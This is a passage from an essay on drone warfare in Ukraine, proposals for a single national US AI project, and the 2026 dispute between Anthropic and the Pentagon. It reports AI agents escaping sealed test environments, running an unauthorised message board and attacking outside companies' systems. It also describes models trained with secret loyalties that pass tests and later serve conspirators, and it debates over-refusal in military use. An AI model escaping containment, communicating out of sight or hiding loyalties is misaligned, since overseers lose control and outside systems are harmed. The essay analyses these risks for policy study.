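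The Ukrainian ministry says that a human decides whether to use AI in an attack, which is weaker than promising that a human will choose every target. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert says that an operator could guide a drone to an area, where it would search for a target and identify it without further contact. If the drone then attacked, it would be an autonomous weapon. According to UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*, the ministry wants every drone at the front to have AI for navigation, target recognition and attack. Switching from human to automatic target selection may therefore soon require little more than a software update.

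Azhnyuk told NPR that Ukraine would lose if Russia let AI make decisions and Ukraine refused to, because humans take minutes or longer to do what a machine does in microseconds. This argument is strong for shooting down incoming drones, where a delay may cause the defence to fail, but weaker for attacking a petrol station, which can still be hit ten minutes later.

### Which system adapted better

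Expert opinion has changed more than once. In the winter after Rubicon's creation, the Institute for the Study of War warned in *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* that the reform could make those units less effective. The following year's fighting went against that forecast. By late 2025, The Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* reported that Ukrainians increasingly realised they had lost their lead in drones. Bob Tollast of RUSI, a British think tank, thought Kyiv needed a clear, centralised plan of its own, according to the think tank's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine's drone warriors* (2025).

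In 2026 the advantage moved back towards Ukraine. Horowitz and colleagues attribute much of Ukraine's success in retaking 78 square miles in five days in February to the growth of its drone operations, and The Strategist judged in August that Ukraine still had an edge. In September Russia withdrew Rubicon units from northern Donetsk after heavy losses, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian forces strike elite Russian 'Rubicon' drone unit in occupied territory* (2026). *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* (Sokolov, 2026) concludes that Russia can mobilise huge resources quickly but struggles to keep innovating.

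Ukraine's recovery had causes other than dispersal. SpaceX damaged Russian troops' communications in February by cutting off their unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals. The United States supplied Hornet drones. The campaign against Russian supply lines also grew with what The Kyiv Independent calls a surge of state procurement. Ukraine's inventors already had ideas in 2025, but many of their factories stood partly idle because nobody was paying for full production.

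It therefore seems that dispersal sped up invention and that concentration spread proven methods faster. But CNN, in a report that KION carried, credits Rubicon with pioneering fibre-optic drones, so a central body with skilled crews can also innovate. Brave1 Market can spread a good design without a central order, because every unit can see which drones are popular. The evidence that dispersal produced incompatible designs and uneven supply is also weaker than the evidence that it produced new drones quickly.

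Dispersal has also made Ukraine's industry harder to bomb. Horowitz and colleagues write that Russian strikes have failed to reduce drone production meaningfully because it is spread across many workshops. Rubicon is more exposed, since a unit that gathers the best instructors in one place risks losing them together. In November 2026 Ukraine hit a Rubicon base more than 100 kilometres behind the front and said it had killed specialists who trained other operators, a claim it has an obvious interest in making.

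Each side has borrowed from the other. Rubicon was partly a response to Ukraine's Drone Line, a programme to build up its best drone units, and Russia later developed its own Drone Line. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* finds that Ukraine has copied, and in many ways surpassed, methods that Russia pioneered. Ukraine has also added central institutions, including the AI centre and a separate drone branch of the armed forces. According to *Russia's Drone Line Experiment*, published by Two Marines, that branch can support front-line army corps without being under their commanders, which causes some of the coordination problems that people usually blame on dispersal.

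### Why frontier models are different

A workshop can build a new drone for a few hundred dollars and learn within days whether it works, so hundreds of makers can fail without much harm to the whole effort. A full-sized training run for a frontier model costs so much that even a rich country can afford only a few. Ukraine's experience therefore supports decentralised AI development mainly where researchers can test ideas on small models first.

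Drone developers at the front also get clearer feedback than frontier AI developers usually do. A drone hits the vehicle or misses it, and a bad design wastes little more than money and a chance to hit the target. AI developers can test a model on mathematics or programming, but they may not discover a dangerous flaw until millions of people are using it. Drones are also easier to copy, since each army can collect the other's from the battlefield and take them apart, whereas the weights of a closed model stay on its developer's servers.

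Azhnyuk told NPR that the AI in his drones is very different from the AI in data centres. Russia has done well with drones while hardly competing in frontier AI. Its national strategy aims to raise computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030, and CSIS found that Russian developers build on open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek instead of training large ones from scratch. The war is much better evidence about how to use existing AI than about how to organise the few projects that can afford to build the next frontier model.

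## Proposals for a single national AI project

Some Americans think frontier AI is too dangerous, and matters too much in the contest with China, to leave to private companies. They want a national project that would put development of the strongest models under government direction, often in a single organisation. Most have in mind the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its history suggests that a democracy can centralise a technology for a few years, get it before a dictatorship does, and remain a democracy.

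### From forecast to legislation

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running a project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government could work with a joint venture of AI laboratories and cloud providers without owning the companies, much as the Pentagon works with Boeing. Aschenbrenner offers this mainly as a forecast but also defends it, because he expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to be the most powerful weapon of all and thinks no start-up could keep it secure or should control it.

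By December 2026 the companies had not merged, though the government had become more involved. Since June it has reviewed new models before release, according to a column in the Hindustan Times, *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* The columnist expects the security agencies to absorb the best laboratories if the companies cannot sell what they develop, because investors would then stop funding the work.

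In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*). MeriTalk reports that this was the first of 32 recommendations. The commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with leading AI companies, and that the Pentagon give the work a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders ahead of others. Neither measure would force the companies to merge, so the money could go to several competing laboratories.

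Others want allies to take part. After the release of DeepSeek R1, Ferguson (2025) called for governments and companies in the advanced democracies to mobilise jointly on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner models his proposal on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Under his plan, Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain. Countries outside the alliance, including non-democracies, would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

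Calls made in 2026 focus more on ownership. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies in a one-time tax and put it in a public fund worth about $7 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026). The fund would pay out roughly 5 percent of its value each year, giving every American more than $1,000. The bill had no listed cosponsors at that point, Columbia Gorge News reported, but President Trump had also spoken of a government stake as "a partnership with the American public". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to the bill but admitted that it appealed even to conservatives (Ma, 2026). Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, has been telling other executives for months that the government will nationalise their companies (Fortune,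 2026).

Public ownership of shares would not create a single project, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could keep competing with half their stock in a public fund. But a government that controlled the voting rights could later push them to merge. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning OpenAI and Anthropic into government agencies, with research organised like a national laboratory and computing run separately. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that rich men should not own.

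### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which his administration has compared to the Manhattan Project. It combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, decades of federal scientific data and automated laboratories (Li 2025, *America's Genesis Mission*). The aim is a continuous cycle in which, for example, a model proposes a new material, robots make and test it, and the results improve the model's next proposal. The government hopes for advances in nuclear fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors.

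Technology companies collaborate with the mission but still compete with one another to build their own frontier models. The government is therefore centralising scientific resources it largely owned already so that it can use AI, but it has not taken charge of AI development.

Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with links to China's intelligence ministry, and calls the comparison with the Manhattan Project little more than a political rallying point. Apart from the comparison, Li objects that the administration has cut federal research funding while starting a programme that needs steady money for many years, and that universities, agencies and companies will all hesitate to share their most valuable data.

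### What the Manhattan Project did

The bomb programme began slowly. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that a bomb might be possible, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for funding for his experiments and received only $6,000. Aschenbrenner adds that a British report concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, but American officials ignored it until that December.

From September 1942 General Leslie Groves ran the programme. Nobody knew the best way to make bomb material, so Groves paid for several. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, separate plants used magnets, porous barriers and heat to extract the rare kind of uranium used in bombs. At Hanford in Washington State, reactors made plutonium. Private companies built and operated most of the plants under army contracts, often without knowing what the product was for.

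Having one commander helped the Manhattan Project when things went wrong. None of the uranium plants worked well enough alone, so Groves's engineers ran them in series, feeding the output of one into the next. In 1944, when tests showed that plutonium would go off too early in the planned bomb, the Los Alamos laboratory reorganised within weeks around a different design. Rival companies could hardly have joined up their half-finished plants or reassigned one another's scientists. Groves had first claim on money and materials, so he could keep promising routes open, unlike the central funder Qian and Xu describe, which closes them too early.

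The National Interest (2025) attributes the Manhattan Project's success to decades of scientific work, an open research culture and knowledge shared with close allies, above all Britain, as well as to three years of central command. A government that kept AI research secret for a long time might use up such an inheritance without replacing it.

German chemists had discovered nuclear fission, but Germany never made a comparable attempt to build a bomb. In 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. Small groups carried on, competing for the same uranium and heavy water, and none got a reactor to work. They had so little money that their failure is poor evidence against dispersed research.

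Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued, and the United States used its bombs on Japan. The essayist Gwern thinks the project's leaders should have asked at that point what they were still racing for. He asks a similar question of people who want to win an AI race, because he thinks a one-year lead achieves nothing unless whoever holds it knows how to use it.

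Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project from early on, even though its secrecy kept most of Congress, and Harry Truman while he was vice-president, from knowing about it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories before it could use what Fuchs had told it, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them.

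### Where the analogy breaks down

The Manhattan Project reached its goal in July 1945, when a test in the New Mexico desert showed that the bomb worked. AI developers have no comparable endpoint, since a better model follows each one they release. Li describes the competition as a protracted war that runs from basic research to industry, and doubts that a central platform can steer a technology whose path is still hard to predict. The lack of an endpoint matters for democracy as well as efficiency, because it leaves an emergency organisation with no obvious date on which to give its powers back.

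Supporters can reply that superintelligence is the finishing line, because the first country to have it could prevent others from using it for harm. Whether they are right depends on how decisive a lead of months would be. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, call the idea of a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided. (Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer.) They expect AI to be useful in countless fields, so the country that applies it best will gain most, an argument close to Ding's about diffusion. Secrecy would hinder this because people adopt technology they trust. By their count, nuclear power has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with weapons has badly slowed its growth.

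Chessen and Martell would rather copy the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian. It cost about 0.4 percent of national income a year, roughly the same share as the Manhattan Project and equivalent to $100 billion a year today. An AI version would fund safety research, power stations, education and technical approaches that companies neglect. They fear that a race to build the largest data centres would favour China, which is expanding its electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. However, Apollo had an even clearer end point than the Manhattan Project, and their programme would also need a great deal of new electricity.

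The bomb was also a government project from the start, whereas private companies began AI development and pay for it. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* considers this the most important difference. Tooze (2026) notes in *Against historic normalization* that AI is funded by private fortunes, junk bonds and complicated financing, and repeats a colleague's observation that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that took over the AI companies would have to decide what to do about their investors and lenders. Once it had, it might be able to stop a dangerous training run more easily than a company could, because a pause would not bankrupt it.

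Gibbons points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that nuclear states work hard to keep weapons in their own custody, while AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. A national project would have to give up much of this income or relax its control over its models. Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses to follow once the initial danger has passed, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. An aircraft maker could sell the airliner and keep the bomber secret, but the same general AI model may both write a company's invoices and find flaws in a bank's software.

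Military importance alone has not always led to a government project. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies to Aschenbrenner that private owners mostly developed and spread electricity, even though tanks and missiles depend on it. This is a good answer to the claim that a government project is inevitable, but a weaker answer to the claim that there should be one, because no country ever gained a decisive advantage by having electricity a few months before its enemies.

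### Would one project lengthen the American lead?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought have made the fullest comparison of one Western project with several. A merger would end the competition that tempts American companies to neglect safety, but they expect this to help less than it might seem, because teams inside one project can also race each other and regulation can restrain separate companies. Competing companies also have reason to look for faults in one another's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

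A single national project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. In an invented example, separate American companies would take 24 months to build some dangerous capability and China would take 32, an American lead of eight months. If pooling the companies' chips cuts the American time to 18 months and China does not react, the lead grows to 14 months, and the project can use several of them for safety work. If China also pools its resources and finishes in 24 months, the lead shrinks to six months. If bureaucracy and lost competition then delay the American project by three months, the lead shrinks to three.

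Pooling American AI development in a single project lengthens the United States' lead over China only if it saves the United States more time than it prompts China to save. If both countries save time, both get dangerous capabilities sooner, and researchers have less time to make them safe.

Hadshar and Davidson think China would probably speed up its AI development in response, though they accept that it might have too few chips. China's five-year plan gives artificial general intelligence little weight, so China could redirect resources to it if the United States announced a project to get there first. China might also try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If Congress had funded the project to beat China, stopping for safety tests would be politically hard, even with a comfortable lead.

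Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and two co-authors warned in 2025 that a rival might sabotage such a project or attack it first. They objected that the Commission's plan "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). Experts at RAND replied that cloud computing leaves an enemy no single site to knock out. This argument applies better to today's scattered companies than to a national project with one enormous data centre.

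Some advocates think that centralisation will happen anyway, so it is better to start early and do it well. Rising costs do tend to reduce the number of projects, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that they will reduce it to one. If a new generation of models costs $200 billion to train and brings in $500 billion, two developers can split the market and still make a profit.

### Protecting the weights

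Aschenbrenner's best argument for government control is that private companies cannot keep superintelligence from foreign spies. He thinks a developer facing the full effort of Chinese intelligence would need to vet and constantly monitor its researchers, confine their work to secure rooms and defend its data centres against physical attack. Few companies would impose these restrictions on researchers who could work for a competitor without them.

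Events in 2026 made the companies' security look worse. OpenAI agents that had escaped from a supposedly sealed test environment attacked Hugging Face in July. Gibbons reports that the agents had first set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Daalder writes in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that Anthropic then searched its own logs and found that its models had escaped from tests three times and attacked real companies' systems. A company that finds out only afterwards what its own models have done could easily miss a careful spy. But nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably, and a government project would have to hire many of the same researchers to work on it.

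A single project would give spies fewer targets. If each of five companies had an independent 20 percent chance of having its model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 67 percent. A single project with a 40 percent chance of theft would be safer. But it would also be a more valuable target, and foreign governments would probably attack it harder and earlier. A very large project might also have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller ones. An alliance would add still more insiders, such as the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos through the wartime alliance with Britain.

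Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising AI development would do more to keep model weights from small states and criminals than from China, which has the skill to get past strong defences and would have more reason to try. They also think the government could in principle protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves, as it does with firms that make secret weapons. The need for security is therefore a strong argument for state direction, but much less so for a single project.

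### How a small group could take power

A group that tries to seize power in a democracy needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out its orders, and enough of them may refuse. Capable AI would weaken this protection by doing these people's work. The people who control how a model is trained could give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in every test but serves them when an opportunity comes. If the government then used the model in its ministries, networks and armed forces, by the time the conspirators acted it would have replaced many of the people who might have refused, and it would carry out the conspirators' orders.

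Hadshar and Davidson argue that a single project would make this easier. Outsiders would have less access to its models, so they would have nothing equally strong to resist with, and few of them would have the expertise to detect a secret loyalty. The project would also be close to the president, so a corrupt leader would need to win over fewer people. Mainly because of these risks, their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though they call this very uncertain.

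Aschenbrenner thinks private control of superintelligence is more dangerous than government control. He argues that the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and would not need the staff's cooperation once AI had replaced most of them. He compares government control with the American army, which could already seize the country. Laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented this for centuries, and nobody proposes giving several companies their own nuclear arsenals as a better safeguard.

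The comparison is a good one, but it depends on generals who might refuse illegal orders. If machines replace them, the old safeguards survive only if the machines are built to refuse such orders too, and the few people running a single project would be in charge of that.

Most of the proposed safeguards divide authority. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting a central project to the initial training and safety testing of models, and leaving private companies to adapt and sell models nearly as capable as the project's best. The law could forbid the project to lobby, buy advertisements or invest in the media. Aschenbrenner would require the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, and hopes that allied governments would act as a further check. Separate teams answering to different overseers could check for secret loyalties by inspecting the training data and testing the finished model,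 which no individual would be able to alter alone.

Such checks take time, and a project meant to win a race has little time to spare. They also block good ideas as well as bad ones, as Sah and Stiglitz showed. Having several overseers gives little protection if one president appoints them all. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it became hugely powerful, and say they have not seen a convincing answer.

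They also suggest safeguards for competing companies, in case one gets far ahead. The leader might have to sell its rivals the weights of any model that took a tenth or less of the effective compute used for its best one. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, rivals would never be more than about a year behind. This rule would protect against a domestic takeover but make foreign theft easier, because every sale would give spies another site from which to steal powerful weights.

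### Distrust of companies and distrust of government

Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, argues for public control on democratic grounds. He points out that the United States does not let companies build or own nuclear weapons, yet leaves them almost free to develop a technology that the head of Anthropic has compared to weaponisable nuclear material. Gibbons adds that voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him and officers can refuse an unlawful launch order, whereas the heads of AI companies answer mainly to investors. But she asks for binding rules on every developer, which would not require the government to run an AI company itself.

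In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, rejects all forms of government control. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and Thierer doubts that officials would have picked them. Officials responsible for an industry tend to protect the firms already in it. Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to regulate American airlines in the 1970s, found the regulator so captive to the airlines that he helped abolish it. The Cato Institute (2026) likewise wants the government to regulate AI companies without owning them.

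Thierer's most persuasive evidence is that the Trump administration has recently taken stakes or special shares in about a dozen companies, and used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials could put the same kind of pressure on an AI company to control its models' answers about the government. China already restricts which subjects its models can discuss, and a single American project would leave citizens with no competing model to consult.

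Thierer proposes general taxes and regulations instead, but says little about espionage, the strongest part of Aschenbrenner's case. Private ownership may also protect companies from political pressure less than Thierer hopes. The government had no stake in Anthropic when the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

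## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over two exclusions in the company's terms for supplying its AI and ended with the government treating the company as a danger to national security. According to Arab News, no American company had ever publicly received this designation under the main law involved, which Congress wrote to protect military systems from foreign sabotage. The case raises the question of who in a democracy should set the limits on military AI.

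### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin used emails and sworn statements to reconstruct what happened next. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

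In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand.

A military operation abroad then made defence officials more suspicious. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in the operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but officials had begun to doubt whether they could depend on Claude in combat.

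Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

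Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, including non-military ones. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two different laws. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

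The designation threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of the contract did. More than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm, and it told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The law at issue concerned the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. Once Claude is running on a military system, the company cannot alter it, switch it off or see what users ask. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon tests it first.

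The government dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude and argued that it could not trust the company, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that punishing Anthropic for its criticism violated the constitutional right to free speech, and that the government should have let the company respond before acting. Anthropic lost only some claims against agencies that had taken no final action and its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

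Lin thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined the government's case, because using it would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. But the two threats are less contradictory than they look, since an army that depends on a product may reasonably want either to guarantee the supply or to replace the supplier. It is harder to explain why the Pentagon would keep negotiating with a company it believed might sabotage its systems.

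On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That designation was based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

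Judge Karen Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

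| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
| Chance to respond | None before the government acted | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Effect | Blocks one designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

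The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because the laws were different. That explains why the courts disagreed over definitions, but not why they disagreed over motive. The disagreement over motive may be partly because Lin was also judging Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the two men had announced in posts attacking the company's politics. The Washington case concerned a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work.

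Katsas's reading of "manipulate" could apply to every leading AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. CCIA, a technology industry association, called the decision troubling for a similar reason in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary, although Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind. In October the government used the same law against DeepSeek, citing the company's obligation to give the Chinese government certain access, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). That obligation is much closer to the usual idea of a supply chain risk.

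On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

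The petition was still pending in early December 2026. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work and from the work contractors do for it, but other agencies and companies can still use Claude.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon can appeal to Gibbons's contrast between elected leaders and company executives. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Washington majority wrote that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". If every supplier could add its own exclusions, the army's abilities would depend on the opinions of a few executives. People who approve of Anthropic's two limits might feel differently about a company that refused to let its software help defend an ally.

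Commanders also need to know before an operation starts what their software will do. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Such an arrangement would be useless during a missile attack. The limits may also be hard to apply. A system that picks out and shoots down incoming drones is an autonomous weapon by most definitions, but few people would object to it as they would to a machine that hunts people.

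Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. A refusal that Anthropic had trained into Claude could have caused such a shutdown, but a contractual limit could not, because the company had no technical way to enforce it. Claude had refused some government requests. In the incident that the government cited repeatedly in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

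An "all lawful uses" clause would not remove trained refusals from Claude or from a competitor's model. The Pentagon could reduce the risk of a sudden refusal by testing models under realistic conditions and requiring suppliers to correct the refusals it finds, though no test can cover every situation in a war. This risk is therefore a better argument for demanding technical standards than for the clause.

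The two sides disagree about what Anthropic forbids. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState, a conservative site, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted.

### Anthropic's argument

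Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. This concern is plausible, since automatic target recognition has caused errors in Russian drones. A developer may also know more than its customer about how its model fails. But unreliability is a reason to wait until the technology improves, and the Pentagon has its own engineers who can judge when it has.

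The objection to mass surveillance would remain even if Claude were perfectly reliable. Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. It might be lawful to record every conversation held in public, an example Amodei had given earlier, or to buy records of where people's phones have been. A clause that allows all lawful uses would therefore allow surveillance that legislators never prohibited because they did not foresee it.

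Anthropic also claimed a supplier's ordinary freedom to refuse a customer's terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company's model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, and wrote in her March ruling that it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. If the Pentagon had done so, neither side would have imposed its terms on the other. The government went further and threatened Anthropic's business with everyone else.

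Neither court held that the Pentagon had to respect Anthropic's limits. Lin protected the company's right to defend them in public without reprisals. In practice, a supplier that wants to restrict military uses can refuse a contract, but it has no legal right to keep both the contract and the restrictions.

### Leaving the limits to Congress

Some critics think that Congress should set these limits by law, rather than leaving them to the Pentagon or a company. Gibbons similarly calls for binding rules on every AI developer. The meaning of "all lawful uses" already depends on the laws Congress passes. If Congress banned agencies from building profiles of citizens out of purchased data, the clause would no longer permit the Pentagon to do so with any company's model.

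A law would address the main complaints on both sides. Elected representatives would make the decision, commanders would know the rule in advance, and a cautious company would not lose business to a less cautious one. On autonomous weapons, Congress would also have to consider whether rival states would accept similar rules.

However, Congress can take years to agree on a law, while AI companies release new models every few months. The executive might interpret the law broadly and keep its interpretation secret. A majority might also approve surveillance that Anthropic considers an abuse, so a company's freedom to refuse would still have some value after Congress passed a law.

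### What one company's refusal changed

Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the military for long. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. MeriTalk reports that by June, Michael said the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers and was putting models from OpenAI and Google onto classified networks with little disruption.

If four companies make good enough models and each has an independent 50 percent chance of refusing a particular use, all four will refuse only about 6 percent of the time. The Pentagon will find a willing supplier the other 94 percent of the time. As in Sah and Stiglitz's dispersed system, one approval is enough, so a bad use is hard to stop.

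The availability of other suppliers also weakens the government's claim that one company could hold it hostage. A company's refusal can block the government only if nobody else can do the work. The Pentagon evidently found Claude hard to replace at first, since it used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. But within months OpenAI and Google had begun supplying models too, which reduced its dependence on Anthropic. If one company had made all the frontier models, its refusal would have mattered far more, and the government would have had a much stronger reason to compel or nationalise it.

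Anthropic's limits would have had more effect if its competitors had insisted on the same ones. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed court briefs supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, while their employers supplied the Pentagon. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater", though he was judging a competitor. Companies that might have joined Anthropic also saw how refusing had harmed it, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

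The courts limited what the government could do to Anthropic. In the California case, Mondaq reports, the government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all commercial dealings with the company. Civil liberties groups, retired officers and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington. In November, while the dispute continued, the company sold shares to the public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

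A Chinese AI company that defied the army could not count on any of this, as the treatment of Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, suggests. But even in the United States, Anthropic waited almost four weeks for its first court order, while customers and investors worried about dealing with it. A small start-up that depended on government contracts might have accepted the Pentagon's terms before the deadline.

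## Weapons rules that a rival breaks or refuses

If Congress banned weapons that choose their own targets, the law would bind American forces but not Russian or Chinese ones. The United States accepted a similar imbalance in 1969, when it gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme ever known, yet the United States lost little by its restraint. Understanding why helps to explain when a democracy can safely keep a norm (a shared standard of conduct, whether or not it is legally binding) that its rival breaks.

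### The secret Soviet programme

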